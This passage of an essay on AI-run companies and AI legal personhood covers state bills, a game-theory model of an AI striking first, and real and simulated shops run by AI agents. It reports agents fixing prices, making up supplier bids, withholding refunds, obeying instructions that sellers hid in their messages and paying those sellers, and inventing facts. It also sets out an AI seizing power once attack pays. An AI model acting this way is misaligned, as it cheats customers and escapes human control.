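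Other bills focus on blame. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI" (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). The bill passed the state's House 94 to 2 in March 2026 and reached the Senate floor calendar in April (PolicyRisk, *Oklahoma HB 3546*, 2026). In September a Kentucky legislator proposed barring anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

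Liebman quotes the federal definition of a person, which in acts of Congress includes corporations and companies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that an AI cannot be an author under the Copyright Act. This ruling affects AI-run companies because a company cannot own the copyright in a work that never had a human author. The company could still own its computers, bank balance and shop.

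To close the gap, a law would have to regulate companies instead of AI. It could require every company to have at least one human with the power to overrule its software, and dissolve any company that went 90 days without one. Someone could still take the job for a fee and never overrule anything, so the law would also need to make that person liable for failing to supervise.

### The case for a ban

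Harari called for a global ban on AI personhood at Davos, according to Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*. His organization, Sapienship, has also called for an international ban. He fears "corporations without humans that could become the most successful corporations in the world". With no human behind them, these corporations could lobby politicians and sue people.

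That fear is about companies, so a treaty with Idaho's wording would do little to address it. A treaty that covered companies would face the competition for registrations that LoPucki describes. If Argentina stayed out, founders could register there, although other countries could still refuse to let those companies trade within their borders.

The fullest case for a ban comes from the Future of Life Institute, an organization that works on large-scale risks from AI. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) distinguishes a "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from a "thick" one that adds political rights such as voting. He objects to the thick kind because AI can be copied. If each copy had a vote, a company could create a million voters overnight. If the copies had a right to free speech, they could flood public debate at almost no cost and go to court against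 rules requiring labels on AI-generated content.

Brakel's main objection to the thin kind of legal personhood is that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks on its behalf and let it fail when something went wrong. Firms can already do this with subsidiaries, as William Carlton did with his taxi companies, so a ban on AI personhood would block a new way of doing this but leave the existing one. Brakel also writes that companies differ from AI because each of their decisions can be traced to an identifiable human director, but this would not be true of an automated company.

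He also doubts that an AI can take responsibility in any meaningful sense. Nobody knows whether a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter a machine as punishment deters a person. Brakel quotes the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences". In October 2026 the Pope told a group of AI scientists that giving AI rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News.

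The public seems to agree. In a June 2026 poll of registered American voters, 77% said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The results don't show what voters think should happen to a company that uses AI for every decision.

Future of Citizenship raises some of the same worries as Harari but asks what he would use instead of personhood. Medieval law could hold a bale of hay guilty if it fell on someone's head, whereas modern law holds the owner of the hay or the barn responsible. This approach works for AI as long as it has an owner who can pay, but it may become harder to show that the owner did anything wrong as the AI acts more independently. Strict liability, which makes an owner pay without proof of carelessness, would solve that problem without making the AI a person.

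The Regulatory Review objects to making the state laws permanent. It proposes that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, so that someone has to review the science again. Legislators can already repeal the laws at any time, but an expiry date would force them to decide whether to keep them.

### The case for limited rights

Chesterman finds that usefulness is not yet a good enough reason to make AI a legal person. The injured cyclist, for instance, does not need to be able to sue the driving software, because the law could require the bakery to insure its van.

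AI Frontiers suggests that the threat of losing money or computing power might make an AI agent with goals obey the law, even if it felt no fear, because it would need these resources to pursue its goals. For example, a judge could bar an AI that broke the law from using data centres. This partly answers Brakel's doubts about punishment, but AI Frontiers admits that nobody yet knows when such incentives would work.

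The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI should be able to own property and make contracts. These rights would let the legal system hold AI accountable, and would give it a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them.

A simple game with invented numbers shows how this could work. People and a powerful AI each decide whether to keep the peace or strike first. People would strike by shutting the AI down, and the AI by seizing power stations and computers. In each cell, the first number is what people get and the second is what the AI gets.

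| | AI keeps the peace | AI strikes |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| People strike | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the AI holds back, people get 8 by striking and 5 by holding back. If the AI strikes, they get 2 by striking and 0 by holding back. People therefore do better to strike in either case, and so does the AI. Both end up with 2, although they would each have had 5 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

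Now suppose that peaceful trade would be worth another 4 to each side. Peace then gives each side 9, more than the 8 it would get by attacking a peaceful partner. But the extra 4 depends on property and contract rights, because trade on this scale requires enforceable promises. If an AI without these rights designed a better battery in return for a share of the sales, and the manufacturer refused to pay, the AI could neither sue nor own the money. Expecting this, the AI might never offer the design.

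They do not guarantee peace. If the AI expects people to strike, it still gets 2 by striking and 0 by waiting, so peace requires each side to trust the other. Trade makes that trust reasonable, whereas it would have been foolish in the original game.

The main objection is that wealth also brings power. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* notes that personhood could let AI systems accumulate resources legally and concentrate power. Suppose the AI in the game spends its earnings on robots, computers and political influence until a successful attack would be worth 12 to it. Peace is still worth only 9, so the AI would do better to attack. People who saw this coming would have a reason to attack while they still could, and the AI would know that.

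Trade might also become less valuable to the AI if machines eventually did everything more cheaply than people, because it would gain less from buying what people make. Taxes or limits on what an AI could own might keep the value of a strike below 9, but only if the state could still collect taxes from a very rich AI. AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without any legal rights.

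An AI that controls a company could already make many of these trades through it and accumulate the same wealth. The company would own the battery design and sue the manufacturer. According to AI Frontiers, such companies might soon provide evidence of how AI responds to legal incentives. The evidence would be useful only if the AI cared whether its company kept its money.

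## What happened when AI agents ran real businesses

Since 2025, AI agents have managed several small shops with real stock, customers and money. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, helped set up the best-documented ones. No AI is publicly known to control a company without human owners. People own these shops too and do all the physical work, so the shops mainly test whether software can take over the manager's job.

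### A fridge in an office

The first shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. The model's instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine, gave it some starting money, and stated that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

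Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could search the web, and it kept notes because a full record of the business would have been too long for the model to process at once. It emailed Andon Labs when it needed physical work done, and Andon Labs charged by the hour. The email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the shop never dealt with an independent supplier.

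Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but bad at making money from them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it for free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

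Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. That would explain the discounts, but resuming them so soon looks more like a memory failure.

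The oddest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know exactly what triggered this. The company warns that in an economy run by many agents, those built on similar models might fail together, much as shopping agents with the same bias would.

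According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's other agents had made a meaningful profit either, although its staff regularly intervened. One agent even extended its happy hour price to future purchases by selling credits for them, in effect borrowing from its customers on very poor terms.

### Better tools and a chief executive

Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed several things at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a second phase that used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, compare suppliers with a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

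Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The model, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, so the results do not show how much each contributed. Customer behavior also changed, since many employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

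In another experiment, a second agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Some nights the two agents messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

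Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so they missed many of the same problems. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A third agent, Clothius, was more useful because it had a separate job, designing and ordering custom clothing and gifts. It made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes.

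People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also controlled the money, because Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers and it had to check with a human before every purchase. Claudius once offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge against thieves, and a colleague had to explain that it had no authority to hire anyone.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. The reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock and bankrupted it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Ordinary customers would not have tried as hard, but a shop open to the public has to be able to handle the few people who would.

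### Andon Market

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna a real shop to run in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and provided $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna's instructions were to open a store and make a profit, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and communicates by phone and email.

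The store, Andon Market, opened on 1 April. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that people had helped with the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits. SFist (2026), which quotes him, adds that Luna did not tell applicants up front that an AI would be their only boss. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, though it persuaded one of its new employees to come in at the last minute.

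Luna's choice of stock was not much better. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, many candles, and no price tags. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the store's website written in Luna's name, gave a more positive account thirteen days after the store opened. It reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club, but acknowledged that novelty brings people in only once.

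By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGATE reporter quoted on Slashdot. Automation is supposed to save money, but the store's revenue was far below the cost of running its AI manager. A busier shop could spread that cost over more sales. If the store kept losing about $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last less than eight months, and the lease had about two and a half years left. Some of the $40,000 presumably went on opening the shop, so the monthly loss may have been smaller.

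The store was still open in December. By then, Luna had moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2, according to the display in a photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. The display also shows $26,247.21, but not what that amount measures. If it is the money left, the store kept losing money at a similar or faster pace. It could also be total sales, which would be more encouraging.

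### The first dismissal

According to Pirate Wires, Luna had hired three people by August, when Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired one of them. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. News reports treated this as the first time an AI had fired a human, but by Stan's account, people played a much larger part in the firing.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing further. It recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

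Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works at the store, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. This matters because Luna is not a legal person and could not be sued for unfair dismissal. The arrangement also lets workers who disagree with Luna appeal to people who can overrule it.

The staff often use their own judgment. Felix, a clerk, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview quoted by Slashdot that "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. When Luna asks him to look for something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still considers Luna a decent manager, partly because it is flexible about time off.

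### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the spring, with an agent called Mona in charge. Petersson says such businesses have no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). A lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

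Mona was less good at running a kitchen. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

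PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a positive account of the café's first two weeks. Two weeks is too short to judge a café, especially one that people may visit just to see an AI run it.

### A simulated year of vending

Testing agents in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent must order stock, set prices and pay daily fees while coping with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to a slide from an Andon Labs talk at AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, or rounds of action and response, while the other tests on the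 slide take 175 or fewer.

Scores have risen quickly. According to Futurism, Gemini 3 Pro, Google's best model in late 2025, averaged just under $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed $8,000 early in 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in an August contest against two other models. The contest used a different version of the test, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the standard version.

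In the simulation, an agent turned $500 into $11,182 in a year, but Luna has had nothing like that success with a real shop. One reason may be that the simulation starts the agent off with a business that makes sense. Luna had to come up with a shop that people would want to visit, and no one warned it that it was stocking more candles than they would want.

Agents in the simulation have also used some unpleasant business methods. In the August contest, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up bids from rival suppliers, broke truces and ignored requests for refunds.

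Better behaviour has sometimes meant lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model made less money than its predecessors. It still joined price cartels, but less than they did, and testers found no sign of the earlier models' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. The next model tested, Claude Fable 5, returned to some of the earlier misconduct and made excuses for it, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But misconduct did not guarantee success, because a chart in the AI Engineer talk shows Fable 5 behind at least three other models.

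These agents behaved very differently from Claudius, which gave its stock away, and from Luna, which put up with months of lateness. The difference may come from newer models, from instructions that stress winning, or from the absence of real people to please. If the instructions are the cause, an owner could turn a lenient agent into a ruthless one by rewriting a few sentences. A real shop that fixed prices or withheld refunds would risk lawsuits and fines, which would make these methods less profitable.

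### Agents that buy from agents

Luna sells to people, as Claudius did. For companies to trade without people, agents would have to do the buying as well. Microsoft Research tested this in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents shop for things like restaurant meals on behalf of imaginary customers. In a typical experiment, 100 buying agents dealt with 300 selling agents. Each buyer searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their offers and paid for one.

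The best models got close to the best possible deals for their customers if the search results led them to the right businesses. They did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. All the models tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as offering better quality.

Suppose a restaurant in such a market has $10,000 to spend. It could hire a better cook, or it could buy software that answers buying agents half a second sooner. If the agents take the first acceptable offer, the software is the better investment, and every other restaurant will buy it too. Customers then pay for faster software but get no better food. Hadfield and Koh's argument that independent mistakes cancel out does not apply, because all the agents make the same mistake.

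Some models also obeyed instructions that dishonest sellers had hidden in their messages and sent those sellers all their money, while others resisted. These models are now old, and newer ones may well shop better. But the August vending contest suggests that more capable agents bring new problems to a market, since the agents in that contest could negotiate a price agreement and then cheat on it.

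Neither experiment comes close to a closed production loop. The agents in Magentic Marketplace bought simulated meals for simulated customers. The vending agents also competed for simulated customers, and they did not use one another's products. The experiments show that agents can find one another, negotiate and pay, which the steel and robot firms would also have to do, but neither experiment included mining or manufacturing.

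### What people still did

| Business | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase (2025) | Lost money over about a month | Restocked the fridge, played the wholesaler, corrected invented facts |
| Office shops, second phase (2025) | Few losing weeks by the end | Approved purchases, delivered goods, stopped an illegal contract |
| Andon Market (since April 2026) | $100,000 fell to $60,000 in about five months | Signed the lease, helped with permits, employed the staff, worked in the shop, ran the computers, reviewed the dismissal |
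| Stockholm café (since spring 2026) | Lively first two weeks | Signed the lease, prepared the food, dealt with useless orders |

Luna told Sherwood News that it uses Andon Labs' databases and commercial services for card payments and staff administration, and that it cannot see all the details of how it runs. Andon Labs pays for Luna's computing and maintains the systems it depends on, so the company could switch Luna off, replace it or change its instructions at any time. The owner's controls, in the sense used for Critch's production web, are still intact.

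Other people can now try this. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company autonomously, with access to email, a phone, banking and a web browser. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* advertises a service that creates an autonomous company from a single prompt and runs it "with no human intervention". The advertisement includes no profit or loss figures.

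Even if NanoCorp works as advertised, each company still belongs to a human customer, who types the prompt, receives the profits and can close the business. The law also generally requires a person for tasks such as opening a bank account.

A person still runs a one-person company that uses AI heavily. Suppose a designer sells posters online, and agents answer her email, keep her accounts and buy her advertising. She has no employees, but she chooses the designs, decides what to spend and notices when an agent makes a mistake. If she went hiking for three months, the agents might keep selling her existing posters, but nobody would deal with a lawsuit or a change in customers' taste. Andon Market has the opposite arrangement, with a software manager and human workers.

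Under Argentina's draft definition of an automated company, the designer's company might qualify, as long as her own work did not count as a "human resource" needed for its ordinary operation. Andon Market would not, because it needs clerks. This result is odd because the designer's company, which has no employees, depends on her for every important decision, while Andon Market leaves most of its everyday decisions to software.

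### Copying a good manager

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much more from automated companies. In his essay "What fully automated firms will look like" (2025), he argues that their main advantage will come from copying their workers and managers, not from how intelligent each one is. A company with one brilliant engineer could make a million copies of that engineer. A central copy of the chief executive could learn from everything the other copies did and take part in far more decisions than any human could. A successful company could also copy its entire organization, whereas human companies struggle to reproduce what made them succeed.

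AI managers are easy to copy. Claudius expanded to two more cities within months, and nobody had to train a new shopkeeper for each. Andon Market could also replace the model behind its manager, Luna, without advertising the job or changing the name. But these businesses still lack a manager worth copying. A boss copied from the same model as the worker will also often miss the worker's mistakes, as Seymour Cash did.

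Patel's central executive also depends on retaining what its copies learn, and memory has been one of the agents' weakest points. Claudius went back to offering discounts within days, and Luna forgot a policy it had written. The lessons that lasted longest were the ones people at Anthropic and Andon Labs wrote into the agents' tools and instructions. A rule such as checking the price before making an offer can apply in every shop as soon as someone adds it, which is a modest version of what Patel describes, except that people do the learning.

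He also suggests that a company could spend enormous sums on computing for its chief executive, because good decisions at the top are worth so much. That may be true of a company the size of Google, but at Andon Market the computing bill exceeded revenue, and a better decision about candles could save only a few hundred dollars.

These results suggest a complication for Patel's idea that successful companies will copy themselves and spread. Owners who copy whichever manager earns the most will also copy its methods. An owner who looked only at the balances in the August vending contest would have picked Claude Opus 5, which had made up bids and left refunds unpaid. The results do not refute Patel, who was writing about AI that could do everything a human employee can.

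## How stories entered the argument

The shops that Andon Labs set up all sold to people, real or simulated. Decades earlier, science fiction writers had imagined companies that didn't need people as customers, and people who argue about automated companies still borrow plots and names from those stories. This borrowing can help them ask good questions, but it can also lead them to accept a story's assumptions without checking them.

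### People who must consume

In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague," published in the magazine *Galaxy* in 1954, cheap energy and robots produce far more goods than anyone wants, so the government makes people use them up. EBSCO's *Midas World by Frederik Pohl* explains that ration stamps oblige people to consume, and that anyone who falls behind gets more stamps. The poorest have to consume the most, while the rich are allowed to live simply. Morey Fry and his young wife stuff themselves with food and illegally throw away things they have hardly used. Morey finally has robots use up the goods for him and becomes a hero for the idea.

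The premise came from Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, who had offered it to almost all of his regular writers, according to an introduction by the critic Barry Malzberg quoted in *The Sinister Science* (2021). Malzberg thought the idea "lacks all credibility". The obvious problem is that the government could switch off some of the factories.

Interweave Consulting's *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025) uses the novella to think about missing demand, and points out that in a market, unwanted output would lead to bankruptcies, idle plants and falling prices. But Pohl's characters have more goods than they want, which is nearly the reverse of Citrini's scenario, where dismissed office workers want goods they can't afford.

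Morey's solution is more relevant to a machine-only economy. If a robot wears out a pair of trousers, it is not obvious that anybody has consumed them. Korinek would count the trousers as absorbed by a machine. A statistician who saw only the Frys' purchases would record household consumption, as with the rye bread that nobody wanted. Pohl seems to have noticed the problem, because his Ration Board requires the robots to have "satisfaction circuits", according to Ansible's *Frederik Pohl*. Pohl's people, in turn, consume so mechanically that they become like machines, according to the critic M. J. Ryder, whom Economic Science Fiction's *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* quotes.

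### Factories that cannot stop

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" followed in *Galaxy* in 1955. In the text of Fandom's *Autofac*, the story begins five years after engineers put a network of automatic factories to work in a world war. The war is over, but driverless trucks still deliver food, clothing and razor blades to the survivors, who want to run industry themselves. Three men smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They put the boxes back on the truck, and it tips them out again. Finally they spit out the milk and describe it on a complaint form as "thoroughly pizzled". The factory has no definition of the word, so it sends a talking machine to investigate.

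The men ask the machine to shut the network down. It replies that the factories will begin to stop only when their output "merely duplicates outside production", and at present there is no outside production. The survivors cannot make milk because there are no cows and the network controls all the equipment for making it artificially. They cannot take over the factories until they produce something, which they cannot do without first taking over the factories. Meanwhile, the network is using up the planet's minerals.

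The survivors then provoke neighbouring factories into fighting over scarce materials. The factories wreck one another, but the men find a hidden level still working in the ruins. It sends out metal seeds that build miniature factories. Dick wrote in 1976 that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might develop something like the survival instinct of living things.

"The Autofac Era", a LessWrong post named after the story, borrows its picture of machines that supply people without wanting anything. The post predicts collapse if people stop spending. Dick's factories could not collapse that way, because nobody pays for their deliveries and they mine their own ore, but they would stop when the ore ran out.

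The shutdown rule is perhaps the most useful part of the story for a lawyer. Suppose a founder writes an operating agreement that puts software in charge of a water company until another supplier can serve the town. If the software owns every well and pipe, no other supplier will ever appear, and the software can keep running the company without breaking a rule. The founder should choose a condition that the company cannot prevent, such as a fixed date. Dick's plot makes this mistake easy to recognise, though it does not show how common the mistake would be.

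### A Disneyland without customers

Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland with no children" has stayed in use longer than the argument around it. Scott Alexander used it for the title of a blog post in 2014, and in 2023 the writer L Rudolf L published a short story on LessWrong called "A Disneyland Without Children". In the story, travellers from space find a planet whose companies are still operating after its people have gone.

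Some readers complained that these companies had no customers. This is a reasonable criticism of the story, since a writer who describes busy companies ought to explain what they sell and to whom. It is a much weaker objection to the idea, because the companies could buy from one another, as the steel and robot firms do.

Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland without children" may be partly to blame for the confusion between two different problems. He was worried that a rich and technologically advanced society might contain nobody with experiences. But children are also Disneyland's customers, or at least the reason their parents pay, so the phrase suggests a business with no market too. A planet of conscious machines that bought only factory parts would have somebody to enjoy it but no consumers in the usual sense. Unconscious robots, on the other hand, could be consumers on paper if statisticians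 treated them as households.

### Are companies already AIs?

Stross made the best-known version of a different claim, that corporations are already a form of artificial intelligence, at a hacker congress in Leipzig in December 2017. His talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, dated the invention of AI to between 1553 and 1844, because he meant "the very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". He read out an eighteenth-century legal definition of a corporation and asked whether it sounded like software. Companies, he argued, have goals and absorb one another. In the 1950s a typical company in the S&P 500 lasted 60 years, and by 2017 the figure was under 20. He also argued that a company keeps each employee only while that person does the job more efficiently than software would, and that it can replace even its chief executive.

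He compared companies to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into them. He argued that every company has a hidden goal of bringing in revenue, even if its stated goal is to make cars or beer. A company usually earns revenue by selling its product, but sometimes changing its surroundings is easier, for example when carmakers lobby for roads and for laws that suit drivers.

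Stross did not present *Accelerando* as a forecast. He began the lecture by rejecting the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will soon transform the world, and called the movement that looks forward to it "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He also weakened his comparison of companies to paperclip maximizers, which have one aim and can never change it. Near the middle of the lecture, he said that existing companies have several aims at once, including whatever the person currently in charge wants.

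Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, had published a similar argument about ten days earlier. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, started with an example from Elon Musk, which New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reproduces. In it, an AI told to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that we have already built machines with no remorse or insight, and that "we just call them corporations", a line *Ted Chiang on the similarities* quotes. He thought technology billionaires feared a ruthless AI because they had been ruthless themselves. Cory Doctorow, writing on Boing Boing (2017), said he shared the view of companies as slow AIs, so the three science fiction writers offered only one analogy between them.

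Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepts that companies and AIs might resemble each other, because both could pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people care about, but he objects to using the resemblance to dismiss the danger from AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, he writes, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He also points out that the worry about AI started with Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with billionaires in California, so even a correct account of Silicon Valley's psychology would not refute it.

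*Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, finds a related gap. To show that fear of AI is only a projection of the power of companies, Chiang would need to show that companies are less powerful than people think. Instead he argues that the big technology companies are out of control, which makes it easier to believe that an AI could be. One of Alexander's readers defended Chiang by saying that his subject was always capitalism and that he was borrowing the language of AI risk to describe it. That seems a fair reading of his main point, though it makes his jab at the billionaires look like a distraction.

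### When software does the thinking

Alexander mentions in passing that Facebook consists entirely of "human subunits", which is the weakest point in the comparison between companies and AIs. A company can employ a hundred engineers to test a hundred designs at once, and it can keep better records than any of them. But each idea has to occur to somebody. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in a chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They discussed each move and had strong young players advising them. This organisation brought the group close to Kasparov's level, and they gave him a very hard game, but he won after four months.

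Employees also limit what a company will do, because they can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. LoPucki thinks the need for a willing human accomplice is one of the main safeguards against software-run companies.

Both limits depend on people doing the thinking. If software does it, the company's ideas are limited only by what its models can produce, and it can act on them within seconds without anyone inside having to agree. Stross's word "slow" would no longer apply, and the comparison would no longer be an analogy, because the company would be an AI with property and the right to sue.

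Software has limits too, at least so far. Claudius and its chief executive ran on the same model, and neither noticed that the onion contract was illegal. A hundred copies of one model might all miss a problem that some of a hundred employees would notice, because the employees have read different books and worked for different bosses. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes, but a company that uses only one will still lack a second opinion.

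A reader in the MetaFilter thread *Dude you broke the future* (2018) raised another objection to Stross, that companies adjust to their customers, rivals and governments, while a paperclip maximizer ignores everything except its own count of paperclips. This is true of a bakery, which will stop making a loaf that nobody buys. It would also be true of the steel firm, which would make less steel if the robot firm bought less. But all the steel firm's feedback comes from another machine-run company, so it could be extremely responsive and still get no sign that the people next door had no clean water.

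### Terminator and *I, Robot* in Argentina

President Milei used two famous stories in his answer to Harari, one of them *Terminator*. He wrote that making AI agents legal persons would not set off "the Judgment Day of Terminator", according to Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. In the films, Judgment Day is the day a military computer starts a nuclear war. Harari's central worry, as the Herald describes it, was that nobody can send an AI to prison. A company that cheats its suppliers and cannot be jailed is nothing like a nuclear war, but a reader who remembers the films may feel that Milei has dealt with the danger Harari raised.

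Milei then answered the point about prison by drawing on Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. He suggested that a sophisticated AI would calculate the consequences of its actions precisely and avoid risks that might lead to bankruptcy, confiscation or forced liquidation. Asimov's robots are careful for a different reason. Their built-in laws put not harming humans first, obeying orders second and protecting themselves third. Milei's companies would have only the third motive, so they would avoid harming people when they expected a court to make them pay for it.

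The stories in *I, Robot* are also mostly about the laws going wrong. In "Runaround", a robot with a weakly worded order and a strong sense of danger walks in circles while two men run out of time. In "The Evitable Conflict", machines that plan the world's economy quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them, because they have concluded that humanity needs the machines. These stories would serve an argument against non-human corporations very well, but they don't show that Milei is wrong about deterrence. The vending machine contests, in which agents fixed prices and withheld refunds, are better evidence on that.

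### Would anybody notice?

In the Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought*, Mark O'Connell takes a position close to Stross's. He argues that companies already act as non-human intelligences that pursue profit whatever the harm, and he cites the psychologist Robert Hare, who called the corporation "in many respects the prototypical psychopath". O'Connell does not mention Stross or Chiang, so he may not have got the idea from them.

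Milei praises the Dutch East India Company for the growth that followed it, but leaves out its slaughter of the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand that they trade only with the company. The company's human directors did not prevent the massacre.

O'Connell's other evidence supports his argument less well. The company Emergence AI ran five simulated societies, each with ten AI agents, for 15 days. The society run by Grok ended in a crime wave and collapse, and the one run by ChatGPT had no crime but lost its whole population within ten days. The one run by Claude was a fairly stable democracy without crime. O'Connell concludes that any organisation run by AI would be a disaster, and sets the Claude result aside because that model is good at recognising tests. This is a reason to distrust the result, but it isn't evidence that a society run by Claude would fail.

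In a post for Oxford's law faculty, Watson asked much the same question as the headline: "has the future been here for longer than we all realise?" How soon people realise depends on their dealings with an automated company. A customer who buys a candle may never know who chose the stock. Job applicants at Andon Market did not know at first that their only boss would be an AI. Someone injured by a memberless company would soon find that there was no director to question in court.

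### Did anyone use a novel as a blueprint?

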